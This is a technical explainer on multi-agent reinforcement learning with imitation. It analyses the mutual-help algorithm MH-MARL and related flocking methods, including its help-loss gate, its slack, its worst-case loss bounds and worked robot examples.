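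Lai, Zha and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Policy Distillation*, compared the two learners' expected returns directly. They proved that a policy that follows the learner with the higher value in each state is at least as good as either learner's own policy. The proof requires exact values. When they tried a yes-or-no gate with learnt values, it misclassified many states and led to poorer policies.

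They therefore replaced the gate with a weight on imitation:

$$\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[V_{\text{peer}}(s)-V_{\text{own}}(s)]\big)$$

If $\alpha=1$, for example, the weight is 2.7 where the peer's value is higher by 1 and 0.37 where it is lower by 1. A small error in the values now changes the strength of imitation slightly instead of switching it on or off. With this version, the best return was more than 10% higher than that of a single learner with twice as many training steps. Average gains could be smaller. In HalfCheetah, with one of the two learning algorithms tested, the average return rose from 2,947 to 3,051.

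Selective imitation has since spread to other kinds of training. *DOPD* (2026), for instance, describes a way to train a student network in which the gap between two better-informed networks determines which one the student learns from for each token of its output.

In all these methods, the learner and the agent it copies have the same task, so the learner has no reason to accept a lower return.

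### Keeping imitation and reward in proportion

An actor that learns from its critic and from examples at once needs a balance between the two. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple way to set it. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out, so imitation has to keep the policy close to actions that the critic has data on. Their policy maximises

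$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_k|Q(s_k,a_k)|}$$

If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared difference is at most 4, but the size of $Q$ depends on the rewards. If a designer gives 100 points for a delivery instead of 1, $Q$ becomes a hundred times larger, and imitation then has little effect on training. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ prevents this, because the scaled critic term then has an average size of $\alpha$ regardless of the reward scale.

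Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha$ to 2.5. Values of 2 and 3 worked equally well, but performance fell on some tasks at 1, which gives imitation more influence, and at 4, which gives the critic more. On a standard set of simulated-robot tasks, their method scored 979 in total, against 975 for the best competitor, and trained in 39 minutes instead of over two hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a simple and strong baseline.

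### Three agents in a flock

The Tsinghua University group that later developed mutual help worked on flocking, in which drones or underwater vehicles travel together to a target. Qiu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) described the simulated task in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations for Flocking Control*. Three round agents, each 0.4 units across, start close together near the middle of a 36-by-36-unit map. Five round and five square obstacles, 3 to 5 units wide, are also in the middle area, and the target is near the edge. Every episode has a new random layout.

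Each agent observes the relative positions of the target and the other agents, its own speed, and the readings of seven forward-facing rangefinders. Its action sets the strength and direction of a force. An episode succeeds only if all three agents come within 3 units of the target in 100 time steps without a collision.

Each agent has its own reward, a weighted sum of six terms:

| Term | Value before weighting |
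|---|---|
| Navigation | How much closer the agent has come to the target since the last step |
| Flocking | Any distance beyond 1.5 units from the flock's centre at the last step, minus any such distance now |
| Collision | $(d-1)^3$ if the nearest obstacle is at a distance $d$ of less than 1 unit, otherwise 0 |
| Crossing | $(d-1.5)^3$ if another agent is at a distance $d$ of less than 1.5 units, otherwise 0 |
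| Time | −1 at every step |
| Stability | Minus the strength of the force |

The cubed terms make the penalties rise steeply. The collision penalty is eight times as large at an obstacle as it is half a unit away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 20 steps ahead counts for 36% of its full value.

The agents have to stay close together without getting too close. If they fly in an equilateral triangle, they avoid both the flocking and the crossing penalties when its sides are between 1.5 and about 2.6 units long (calculated here). This spacing requirement makes the task a reasonable test of cooperation with local rewards, because an agent's movements also affect its teammates' rewards. For example, an agent that swerves round an obstacle can come too close to a teammate, and it also shifts the centre of the flock.

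### Practising on a controller's records

Learning this task from scratch takes many episodes. A hand-built controller can do it fairly well by treating the target as attracting the agents and obstacles as repelling them. Qiu and colleagues' controller succeeded in 80.3% of episodes. They recorded 3,000 of these and used them to train the agents before the agents acted on their own. The method is called PwD-MARL, for "pretraining with demonstrations".

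During pretraining, each agent's actor minimises

$$L_{i,\text{actor}}+\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_i(o_i)-a_i)^2\big],\qquad \beta_i=\frac{2.5}{M}\sum|Q_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the controller's action and the sum runs over the $M$ recorded moments in the current batch. The scaling follows Fujimoto and Gu, except that it multiplies the imitation term where theirs divides the critic term. Either way, the balance doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. But the same constant now has the opposite effect: a larger value strengthens imitation. Relative to the critic term, 2.5 gives imitation 6.25 times as much weight here as it does in Fujimoto and Gu's formula (calculated here).

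The pretraining has no gate, and after 300,000 steps of it the agents stop imitating and continue with ordinary MADDPG. An extra penalty on large network weights keeps their critics from overfitting the limited records.

| Method | Success after 100,000 episodes | Success after 200,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PwD-MARL | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| Demonstrations used throughout training, after Nair and colleagues | 0.855 | 0.903 |
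| MADDPG | 0.858 | 0.876 |

Ablations suggest that imitation contributed less than one might expect. Without the imitation term, PwD-MARL reached 0.901 after 200,000 episodes. Without the critic term in the actor's pretraining it reached 0.874, and without the penalty on large weights 0.872, both slightly below MADDPG. With only three training runs per method, differences of about a percentage point mean little.

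PwD-MARL got only slightly worse when the demonstrations came from a weaker controller, with a success rate of 72.4%, or when there were half as many recorded episodes. Agents that used the demonstrations throughout training, as in the method of Nair and colleagues, did worse than plain MADDPG. Qiu and colleagues argue that continual training on a small, fixed set of records leads to overfitting, and that poor demonstrations limit the agents' performance.

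### Imitating the controller itself

The group's SPA-MARL algorithm ("sub-optimal policy aided multi-agent reinforcement learning"), also from September 2022, avoids the limits of a fixed set of records by letting the agents query the controller directly during training. They can then find out what it would do in the situations they encounter.

SPA-MARL combines this with a gate like that of Nair and colleagues. An agent imitates the controller's action only when its critic rates that action above the one the agent would have chosen. Otherwise, the agent learns from its critic alone. As in PwD-MARL, the average size of the critic's values scales the imitation term. SPA-MARL also changes the target the critic learns from.

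The group tested the trained agents on 2,500 random maps:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SPA-MARL | 0.890 |
| MADDPG | 0.857 |
| Hand-built controller | 0.803 |
| Plain copying of the controller | 0.392 |

Plain copying did less than half as well as the controller it copied. Nair and colleagues had pointed out that behaviour cloning struggles in situations outside the demonstrations. A small error can take an agent into such a situation, where it is likely to make a larger one, and in this task a single collision ends in failure.

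SPA-MARL outperformed the controller, so imitation didn't limit its agents to the controller's performance. But MADDPG also outperformed the controller, without any help, so the fairest measure of what SPA-MARL adds is its lead of 3.3 percentage points over MADDPG. That lead amounts to 23% fewer failures and reflects the gated imitation and the new critic target together.

The choice of maps is unlikely to explain the difference. With 2,500 maps, chance would typically move each success rate by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points (calculated here). Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because the group trained with only three random seeds. PwD-MARL had a similar lead over MADDPG after 100,000 episodes, although the two studies used slightly different reward formulas and distance thresholds.

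### From a controller to teammates

In their 2023 mutual-help algorithm, Qiu and colleagues kept SPA-MARL's yes-or-no gate, its scaling by the critic's values and the flocking task. But an agent now considers the actions that its teammates expect of it instead of a controller's action.

This change makes the original gate too strict. At the warehouse doorway, a Q-filter would keep robot 1 from learning to wait, because robot 1's critic assigns a slightly lower value to waiting than to going first. The 2023 algorithm therefore adds slack, which lets an agent accept a small loss to help a teammate. The margin $\epsilon$ in the 2023 demonstration framework works similarly, but its purpose is to keep the learner from discarding useful demonstrations.

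The new source of actions also makes the algorithm depend more heavily on its critics. The flocking controller worked on four of five maps before any training began. An expected action, by contrast, comes from a teammate's critic, which starts untrained, and the agent's own critic, also untrained at first, determines whether the agent imitates it.

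## The mutual-help algorithm of 2023, step by step

Qiu and colleagues designed the mutual-help algorithm, MH-MARL, to be added to any existing algorithm that has actors, local rewards, and critics that receive every agent's observations and actions. Their main version, MH-MADDPG, gives each agent in MADDPG a third network, which computes how its teammates could help it, and adds a term to the actor's loss that encourages the agent to help its teammates.

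### The expected action network

Robot 2's critic already shows how robot 1 could help at the doorway, because $Q_2$ takes robot 1's action as an input. MH-MARL trains a network to find the value of this input that suits robot 2 best. For each agent $i$, the expected action network $\mu_i$ takes the joint observation $\boldsymbol{o}$ and outputs one action for each teammate. In a team of three, $\mu_2$ outputs an action for agent 1 and another for agent 3. It minimises

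$$L_{i,\text{expect}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-Q_i(\boldsymbol{o},a_i,\boldsymbol{a}_{-i})\big|_{a_i=\pi_i(o_i),\;\boldsymbol{a}_{-i}=\mu_i(\boldsymbol{o})}\big]$$

where $\boldsymbol{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The formula resembles MADDPG's actor loss with the roles swapped, since training adjusts the teammates' actions while the agent's own action comes from its current policy. The teammates' returns don't appear in the formula, so an expected action can be very costly for the agent that would have to take it.

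Suppose (with invented numbers) that $Q_2$ is 4.0 if robot 1 drives into the doorway at full speed, 6.5 at half speed and 8.0 if it stops. Training computes the slope of $Q_2$ with respect to robot 1's speed and changes $\mu_2$ to move its output towards stopping. As Lowe and colleagues point out for MADDPG's actors, this kind of training needs continuous actions, such as a speed or a force, because a critic has no slope between "left" and "right". *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024) introduced suggestion sharing, in which agents send each other probabilities over actions instead of single actions.

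Following a slope uphill leads to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) makes this point about actors, and it should apply equally to $\mu_i$. The expected action is therefore only the best that training has found so far. Qiu and colleagues expect the network's output to become more accurate as the critic does.

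The network also chooses all the teammates' actions together. For example, robots 1 and 3 may be driving side by side towards robot 2, which can get through if they move apart. $\mu_2$ may then output "left" for robot 1 and "right" for robot 3. If robot 3 carries straight on, robot 1's move to the left may not help robot 2. But the next step treats each expected action separately.

### The help loss and its gate

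For each stored moment, agent $i$ receives one expected action from every teammate. The action that agent $j$ expects of agent $i$ is written $\mu_j(\boldsymbol{o},i)$. The help loss measures how far agent $i$'s own action is from these:

$$L_{i,\text{help}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big\lVert\pi_i(o_i)-\mu_j(\boldsymbol{o},i)\big\rVert_2\;g_{ij}\Big]$$

$$g_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\;Q_i\big|_{a_i=\mu_j(\boldsymbol{o},i)}+\eta-Q_i\big|_{a_i=\pi_i(o_i)}>0\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

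The gate $g_{ij}$ evaluates agent $i$'s own critic twice, once with the expected action and once with the action agent $i$ would take now. Both evaluations use the teammates' recorded actions, so any difference between the two values comes from agent $i$'s action alone. The gate opens if the expected action is better for agent $i$, or worse by less than the slack $\eta$. With no slack, it would be the same as SPA-MARL's gate.

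Qiu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.05. In the doorway example, robot 1 loses 0.2 points by waiting, so the gate would stay shut unless the slack were more than 0.2.

The algorithm divides the sum by $n-1$, the number of teammates, regardless of how many gates are open. If only one gate is open, its distance has a weight of 1/2 in a team of three and 1/9 in a team of ten.

The help loss changes only agent $i$'s policy. If it also changed $\mu_j$, training could reduce the distance by making agent $j$'s expected action match whatever agent $i$ was already doing. The critics are trained as in MADDPG. An agent gets no reward for helping, so $Q_i$ still estimates agent $i$'s own return, and the gate can use it to measure how much of that return agent $i$ would lose by helping.

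### Balancing help against the agent's own return

The actor's full loss is the ordinary MADDPG loss plus the weighted help loss:

$$L_{i,\text{actor}}^{MH}=L_{i,\text{actor}}+\alpha_i\,L_{i,\text{help}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\beta}{M}\sum\big|Q_i\big|_{a_i=\pi_i(o_i)}\big|$$

The sum runs over the $M$ stored moments in the current minibatch, so $\alpha_i$ is $\beta$ times the average size of the critic's values. The algorithm recalculates it for every minibatch. As in the group's earlier work on flocking, this keeps the two terms in proportion whatever the scale of the rewards. The slack doesn't adjust this way, so a designer who multiplied all the rewards by 100 would also have to multiply the slack by 100.

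Qiu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2. They don't specify whether they treat $\alpha_i$ as a constant when computing the gradient of the loss. Fujimoto and Gu treat the corresponding average in their formula as a constant that only scales the loss, and Zhang and colleagues do the same.

For a single moment with a positive value $Q$, the total loss is $-Q+2QL_{\text{help}}$, or $-Q(1-2L_{\text{help}})$. If training treated the weight on the help loss as adjustable, it could reduce the total loss whenever $L_{\text{help}}$ exceeded 0.5 by choosing actions that are worse for the agent, which lowers $Q$ (this report's calculation). Qiu and colleagues presumably held the weight fixed.

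### One update in numbers

This invented example shows one update of agent 1 in a team of three, with $\eta=0.05$, $\beta=2$ and a minibatch of one moment. An action is a single number between −1 and 1. Agent 1's policy outputs 0.2, and its critic gives this action a value of 1.00.

| | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action expected of agent 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Value of that action to agent 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
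| That value, plus 0.05, minus 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Gate | open | shut |
| Distance from agent 1's action | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Distance that counts | 0.4 | 0 |

The help loss is $(0.4+0)/2=0.2$. Its weight is $2\times1.00=2$, and the ordinary actor loss is −1.00, so the total is

$$-1.00+2\times0.2=-0.60$$

Training now changes the policy to reduce the total loss. With the weight held at 2, if agent 1 went all the way to 0.6, its own value would fall to 0.97 and the help loss would disappear, giving a total of −0.97. Agent 1 would lose 0.03 of its own return, but the total loss would still fall by 0.37.

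In this example, whether agent 1 takes the expected action therefore depends mostly on the gate. An open gate guarantees that taking the expected action leaves agent 1 worse off by less than 0.05, while each unit of distance that agent 1 moves towards that action lowers the weighted help loss by 1. Moving all the way is therefore worthwhile whenever the expected action is more than 0.05 away (calculated here). The outcome is less clear in a real minibatch, because one policy network has to produce the actions for many moments at once, and a change that suits one moment may not suit another.

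Zhang and colleagues use a loss of the same general form, but theirs draws each agent towards a policy that imitates a human demonstrator. Their gate opens gradually, as a smooth function of the difference in value. If such a gate replaced the one above, with its sharpness set so that a difference of 0.05 counts as one unit, it would let through 35% of the pull towards agent 2's expected action and 2% of the pull towards agent 3's (calculated here). Their gate also adds up the critics of the whole team, so it can open for an action that makes one agent lose a lot if the others gain more. In MH-MARL, the gate depends only on how much the helping agent would lose.

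Zhang and colleagues added their imitation term because an actor that only follows its critic's slope may never reach a better action some distance away. The help loss can also lead an actor to such an action. If agent 2 had expected an action worth 1.10 to agent 1, the gate would have opened and agent 1 would have learnt something useful to itself. An improvement under MH-MARL therefore does not necessarily come from agents making sacrifices for each other.

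### Similarity means distance between actions

Agent 1 imitates agent 2's expected action by making its own action similar to it, with similarity measured by the distance between the two actions. If an action has several components, this is the straight-line distance. For example, a push of 0.3 to the right and 0.4 forward is at a distance of 0.5 from no push.

Numerically similar actions can have very different results. For example, a robot heading for a pillar can get past it by steering slightly left or slightly right, but crashes if it steers halfway between the two. The help loss doesn't reflect these differences, so the ordinary actor loss has to account for them through the agent's own critic.

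Many imitation losses square the distance, including those of Nair and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. The help loss does not, which changes the strength of its pull. In the example, the pull on agent 1's action has a strength of 1 both at 0.2 and at 0.59, just short of the expected action. With a squared distance and everything else the same, the strength would be 0.8 at 0.2 and 0.02 at 0.59 (calculated here).

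With the squared distance, the pull weakens as the action nears its target, so the agent's own interest can stop it short. Suppose the target is 0.6 and agent 1's value falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.97 as its action moves from 0.2 to 0.6. The action would settle at about 0.56, where the weakening pull matches the slope of agent 1's own critic. The unsquared distance gives a constant pull, which brings the action to 0.6. However, this pull can carry the action past 0.6 and then pull it back just as hard, so the action may jitter around the target.

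The difference is larger when two gates are open. Suppose the slack were 0.25, so that agent 3's gate opened as well. Agent 1's action of 0.2 is 0.4 from one expected action and 0.7 from the other, for a total of 1.1. The total is the same at every point from −0.5 to 0.6, so the help loss doesn't favor either teammate's expected action or a compromise between them. Agent 1's own critic determines where in this range its action ends up. If 0.2 is already the best action for agent 1, it stays there and helps neither teammate any more than before.

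The same holds when actions have several components. Every point on the line segment between the two expected actions gives the same help loss, and points off the segment give a higher one. A squared distance would have drawn agent 1 to the midpoint, 0.05.

When three gates are open and each action is a single number, the help loss is lowest at the median of the three expected actions. If teammates expect 0.5, 0.6 and −1, the minimum is at 0.5, whereas a squared distance would be lowest at their average, about 0.03. The unsquared distance therefore gives less influence to a single extreme expectation. This is useful if the expectation comes from a poorly trained critic, but it also reduces the influence of a teammate that really does need something unusual.

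### The training loop

Training alternates between acting and learning. At each time step of an episode, every agent takes the action that its policy outputs plus some random noise, so that it also tries other actions. The replay buffer stores what happened, and the algorithm then updates the agents one after another. For agent $i$ it carries out these steps:

1. Draw a random minibatch of stored moments from the buffer.
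2. Run the teammates' expected action networks on these moments to find out what they expect of agent $i$.
3. Update agent $i$'s policy to reduce the ordinary actor loss plus the weighted help loss.
4. Update agent $i$'s critic, using agent $i$'s local rewards.
5. Update agent $i$'s expected action network, using agent $i$'s critic.

After all the agents have had their turn, the algorithm moves the slowly updated copies of the networks a small part of the way towards the current versions, and the next time step begins.

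The algorithm uses expected actions only after an episode, when it trains on stored moments, and no agent asks for help during the episode itself. The current networks generate the expected actions, so a moment from early in training gets new ones each time the algorithm draws it. Robot 1 may have blocked the doorway hundreds of episodes ago, before robot 2's critic had learnt how harmful this was, but robot 1 can still learn from that moment that it should have waited.

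The extra work grows quickly with team size. Each agent's critic has to rate one expected action from every teammate, so training each of the $n$ agents on one moment adds $n(n-1)$ ratings, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten (calculated here). Each expected action network also has to take in more observations and produce more actions as the team grows.

### What the agents need during and after training

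| Network of agent $i$ | Input | Needed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi_i$ | Agent $i$'s own observation | Yes |
| Critic $Q_i$ | All observations and all actions | No |
| Expected action network $\mu_i$ | All observations | No |

During training, the algorithm needs every agent's observations, actions, local rewards and critic. This is easy to arrange in a simulator or when one operator owns all the robots. After training, an agent needs only what plain MADDPG requires, because any help it gives is part of its learnt policy.

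Some help is impossible to learn because the policy has less information than the expected action networks. Suppose robot 2 needs robot 1 to stop only when robot 2 is carrying a heavy parcel, which robot 1 can't see. $\mu_2$ can output different actions for the two cases, but robot 1's policy has to respond to both in the same way. If robot 2 expects a speed of 0.6 in 70% of such moments and 0 in the rest, and all the gates are open, the help loss is lowest when robot 1 always drives at 0.6 (calculated here). With a squared distance, the loss would be lowest at a constant speed of 0.42, which suits neither case.

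The help loss compares the action that agent $i$ would take with the action that agent $j$ expects it to take. Both are actions of agent $i$, so the agents don't have to be identical. For example, a lorry's action might consist of two numbers, for steering and acceleration, and a crane's of three, for the speeds of its joints. The crane's expected action network would then output two numbers for the lorry, and the lorry's would output three for the crane.

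The team has to stay the same during training because, in the standard design, a critic has a fixed set of inputs for each teammate and an expected action network has a fixed set of outputs. If a second crane joined, every agent would need a new version of both.

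## Which help the algorithm accepts and which it refuses

Qiu and colleagues describe the principle behind the gate: an agent learns to help others if this "does not seriously harm its own performance". The slack of 0.05 expresses that condition as a number. The small examples below, in which a known formula gives each agent's value, show how well this slack protects the helper from serious harm and how much it reduces the team's performance. The examples are invented, and the calculations are this reference's own unless the text names a source.

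### A valuable favour and a pointless one

Robot 1 is driving along an aisle and chooses a number $x$, which is how far it moves aside for robot 2. Its own value is highest at $x=0$, and robot 2's is highest at $x=1$:

$$Q_1=1-c\,x^2,\qquad Q_2=1-b\,(x-1)^2$$

When robot 1 moves from 0 to 1, it loses $c$ and robot 2 gains $b$. Suppose robot 1 starts at 0 and robot 2's expected action network already outputs the best action for robot 2, $x=1$. The gate then opens if $c$ is less than 0.05.

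| | Valuable favour ($c=0.06$, $b=1$) | Pointless favour ($c=0.04$, $b=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| Team total at $x=0$ | 1.000 | 1.999 |
| Team total at $x=1$ | 1.940 | 1.960 |
| Gate at $x=0$ | shut | open |
| Best $x$ for the team | 0.943 | 0.024 |

The gate gets both cases wrong. It refuses help that would nearly double the team's total, because robot 1 would lose slightly too much, and it accepts help that makes robot 1 lose forty times what robot 2 gains.

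No other slack would get both right, because accepting the valuable favour requires a slack of more than 0.06 and refusing the pointless one requires a slack of at most 0.04. The problem is that neither the test nor the help loss includes $b$. The help loss measures only the distance to the expected action. Once the gate is open, it pulls robot 1 towards $x=1$ with a strength of about 2, while robot 1's own critic pushes back with at most 0.08. Robot 1 therefore moves all the way to $x=1$, whether robot 2 gains 0.001 or 1,000.

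A teammate's expected action network outputs an action even when the teammate gains nothing from it. With $b=0$, robot 2's true value is the same for every $x$, and its expected action network will settle on whatever small peak the learnt critic happens to have. Robot 1 will imitate that action too if doing so lowers its own value by a small enough amount.

With two agents and a single decision, wrongly refusing a request can hurt the team more than wrongly accepting one. If robot 1 wrongly accepts, the team loses less than 0.05, because robot 1 can't lose more than the slack and robot 2 loses nothing. The loss from a wrong refusal has no such limit, and here it is 0.94. Accepting can do more damage in a larger team than it does with two agents, because neither robot 2's critic nor robot 1's gate accounts for robot 3's losses. Robot 3 can only defend itself by sending robot 1 an expected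 action of its own.

### The same request can get a different answer

The gate compares the expected action with what the agent would do now, so the answer depends on where the agent already is. For the valuable favour, the gate opens when

$$0.06\,(1-x^2)<0.05$$

which for positive $x$ means above about 0.41. If robot 1's untrained policy happens to start at 0.5, the gate is open and robot 1 learns to move fully aside, for a team total of 1.94. If it starts at 0.3, the gate is shut, robot 1's own critic draws it back to 0, and the total ends at 1. Both outcomes are stable. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights could therefore end with very different amounts of cooperation.

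Whether robot 1 helps also depends on how the request develops. The refusal at $x=0$ assumes that robot 2 asks for 1 straight away, but an expected action network starts untrained and shifts its output gradually. Suppose robot 2 first asks for 0.8. Robot 1 would lose about 0.038 by moving there, so the gate opens and it moves. When the request later rises to 1, robot 1 would lose only about 0.022 more, so the gate opens again and it moves to 1, which it would have refused to do in one step.

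This helps the team here, but the same process can take an agent well past its slack. With $c=0.3$, if a request rises in seven suitably chosen steps, robot 1 loses less than 0.05 at each step but 0.3 in total. The agent's own critic limits this drift only where the critic's slope outweighs the pull of the help loss.

### Adding up the critics instead

There is a more direct way to use the same information. Every agent's critic already takes every agent's action as input, so agent $i$ could simply adjust its own action to raise the sum of all the critics:

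$$L_i^{\text{sum}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{j=1}^{n}Q_j(\boldsymbol{o},a_1,\dots,a_n)\big|_{a_i=\pi_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

This needs no expected action network, gate, slack or separate team reward. In the aisle, the slope of the sum is $-2cx-2b(x-1)$. For the valuable favour, the slope at $x=0$ is 2, and robot 1 moves to $x=0.943$ from any starting point. For the pointless favour, the slope at $x=0$ is only 0.002, and robot 1 stops at $x=0.024$, where moving slightly further would lose it as much as robot 2 would gain.

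Le and Ta use a standard theorem to derive the corresponding rule for policies that choose actions at random. To improve the team's return, an agent should adjust an action's probability according to the sum of all agents' critics. MH-MARL keeps only the agent's own critic from that sum and replaces the others with imitation.

Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018), in *CM3*, built a working version for agents that each have their own goal, such as cars that need to change lanes. The policy parameters $\theta$ change in the direction

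$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m,n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_m(a_m|o_m)\,A_{n,m}\Big]$$

where $A_{n,m}$ compares agent $n$'s expected return after the actions actually taken with its average over the actions that agent $m$ might have chosen. If agent $m$'s choice makes little difference to agent $n$, the comparison has little effect on agent $m$'s training on average. That is the weighing of gains that the gate lacks. The rule also works for separate choices such as "left" and "right", where the help loss needs continuous actions.

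CM3 learnt significantly faster than two of the three methods it was compared with in every test, and faster than the third in four of five. But it also trains an agent alone on its own goal before putting it in a team, and in ablations, it needed all its parts to do this well. The result shows that learning from every agent's critic can work, but not how much this contributes by itself. Qiu and colleagues did not compare MH-MARL with a sum of the agents' separate critics.

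Imitation might still have advantages, most plausibly steadier training. If each critic's slope has an independent error of the same typical size, the error in the sum of ten slopes is about 3.2 times as large. Summed rewards cause similar noise in large teams. Le and Ta reduce it by counting a teammate's rewards only from the first moment the agent's action could have affected them, which leaves the average direction of training unchanged. The help loss limits noise in another way. If robot 2's critic wrongly has a slope of 50 at some moment, the summed loss passes on all of it, while the help loss still pulls with a strength of about 2.

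The algorithm is this steady partly because it ignores how much the help is worth, so it also pulls at full strength toward the pointless favour. A designer could keep the imitation but replace the test with a yes-or-no gate that adds up both robots' critic estimates, as the gradual gate of Zhang and colleagues does for a whole team. That gate would open for the gain of 0.94 and stay shut for the loss of 0.039.

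A limit on the helper's own loss can be useful in itself. If $c=0.9$ and $b=1$, the summed critics lead robot 1 to give up about 0.25 so that robot 2 can gain 0.78. This trade should suit a company that owns both robots, but two companies with one robot each may want a firm limit on what either gives away, so it matters whether the slack provides one.

### How small losses add up

A robot loses very little by giving up 0.05 once, but it makes a decision at every time step, and the gate checks each decision separately. The gate compares helping now with not helping now, assuming the agent then goes on as before.

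The performance difference identity shows what happens when an agent changes its behaviour at many steps. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for a single agent, using returns scaled by $1-\gamma$. A short *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* by Sun (2021) proves it for ordinary returns. For agent $i$, with its teammates' policies held fixed, it can be written as

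$$J_i^{\text{new}}-J_i^{\text{old}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_i^{\text{old}}(s_t,\boldsymbol{a}_t)\Big]$$

When an agent changes its policy, its return changes by the average discounted sum of its new actions' advantages. These advantages come from the old policy's critic, but the average is over the states that the new policy visits.

To prove this, let $V$ be the old policy's expected return from a state. On average, an action's advantage is its reward plus $\gamma V$ of the next state, minus $V$ of the current state. In the discounted sum of these advantages, $V$ of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the new policy's return minus the old policy's return, which is $V$ of the starting state.

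Now suppose every new action costs the agent at most $\eta$, so that no advantage is below $-\eta$. The sum can't be lower than

$$-\eta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=-\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a slack of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent can lose up to 1.0, or twenty times the slack.

An agent can come very close to this worst case. Suppose a robot earns 0.049 for each step it keeps moving and nothing for each step it gives way. If it always keeps moving, its return is 0.98. Giving way at any single step lowers its return by 0.049, which is within the slack. A teammate that always wants it to give way can therefore reduce its return from 0.98 to zero without the gate ever closing.

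The 2023 paper gives no discount factor. The value of 0.95 comes from *Sub-optimal Policy Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Flocking Control* (Qiu, Jin and colleagues, 2022), which used it in a nearly identical task. The MADDPG agents in that paper averaged 44 steps per episode, over which the worst-case loss is about 0.90. Their average reward per episode was 0.82. The comparison is rough, because the bound discounts later losses and the reported average may not. Still, the slack alone doesn't rule out a loss about as large as the agent's entire reward. To lose that much, the agent would have to help at nearly every step and give up nearly the maximum permitted each time, which seems unlikely in flocking, where agents' goals are usually similar.

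A designer could choose the slack with the total in mind. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, did this for a single decision-maker with ranked goals, such as a driver who wants to arrive quickly but would accept a slightly longer route with less manual driving. To keep the total loss on the main goal within $\delta$, they allow each action to lose at most

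$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

A total budget of 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.95 thus allows only 0.0025 per action. They describe this as a worst-case guarantee that a designer can relax in practice. They also measure slack from the best available action, whereas MH-MARL measures it from the agent's current action, so a request that rises step by step can lead an agent further and further from its own best choice.

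### What the bound takes for granted

The figure of 1.0 is guaranteed only if the actual loss from the agent's new action is no more than the slack in every state it reaches, its critic is exact for the current policies, and its teammates do not change. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, state the identity for this situation, in which one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs.

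In mutual help, all the agents change their policies. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives a version of the identity that allows for this. This version still holds for each agent's own return, but it uses the advantages of the whole team's new joint action, and no gate checks those advantages.

For example, two robots in a stored moment are driving towards the same doorway, slowly enough to avoid a crash. Each robot's critic estimates that stopping would lower that robot's return by 0.04 if the other drives on. Both gates open, so both robots learn to stop and neither gets through. The loss can be many times what either gate approved. New experience of the blocked doorway should eventually correct the critics, but the gates do not prevent the mistake. Simultaneous changes can also benefit an agent, since a robot that gives something up may receive more help than it gives.

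The gate also rates actions alongside the teammates' recorded actions, some of which come from policies they have since abandoned. An old sample can therefore make help seem to lower the helper's own return only slightly when it would lower it much more alongside the teammates' current behaviour.

### Halfway between two good actions

The gate rates the action that a teammate requests, but training moves the policy there gradually, and nothing checks the actions in between. Suppose robot 1 is steering left around a pillar ($x=-1$), which is worth 1.00 to it. Robot 2 would like it to go right ($x=1$), which is worth 0.98. The gate opens, since the difference is only 0.02. But steering straight ahead ($x=0$) means hitting the pillar. Let robot 1's value on the left side be

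$$Q_1=1-2\,(x+1)^2$$

which falls to −1 at the pillar. With a help-loss weight of 2, the pull to the right has a constant strength of 2, and robot 1's own critic pushes back with a strength of $4(x+1)$. The two balance at $x=-0.5$, where robot 1's value is 0.5. It has lost ten times the slack and robot 2 still hasn't got what it asked for.

The gate stays open when this happens. It compares the requested action with the current one, so it becomes easier to pass as the current action gets worse. At $x=-0.5$, going right looks 0.48 better than robot 1's current action, before adding any slack. The result is sensitive to $\beta$, because a stronger pull could have carried robot 1 past the pillar and a weaker one would have left it closer to its original course.

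Flocking agents have to get past ten obstacles, so choices like this should be common. The actions in the 2022 version of the task may add another difficulty, because each consists of the strength and angle of a force. If a network outputs the angle as a number from −180 to 180 degrees, then 170 and −170 are 340 apart, although they are nearly the same direction. An agent that starts at one and learns to imitate the other would pass through zero, where it pushes in the opposite direction.

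### Help that works only if everyone gives it

Because an expected action network chooses all the teammates' actions together, a request can backfire if only some of them comply. Suppose robot 2 needs a heavy crate moved, and robots 1 and 3 push with forces $a_1$ and $a_3$ between 0 and 1. The part of robot 2's value that depends on them is

$$2a_1a_3-\tfrac12(a_1+a_3)$$

If both robots push at full force, robot 2 gains 1. If only one does, the crate swings round and blocks the aisle, and robot 2 loses 0.5. Robot 2's network starts from moderate pushes of 0.5 each and learns to output full force as the desired push for both.

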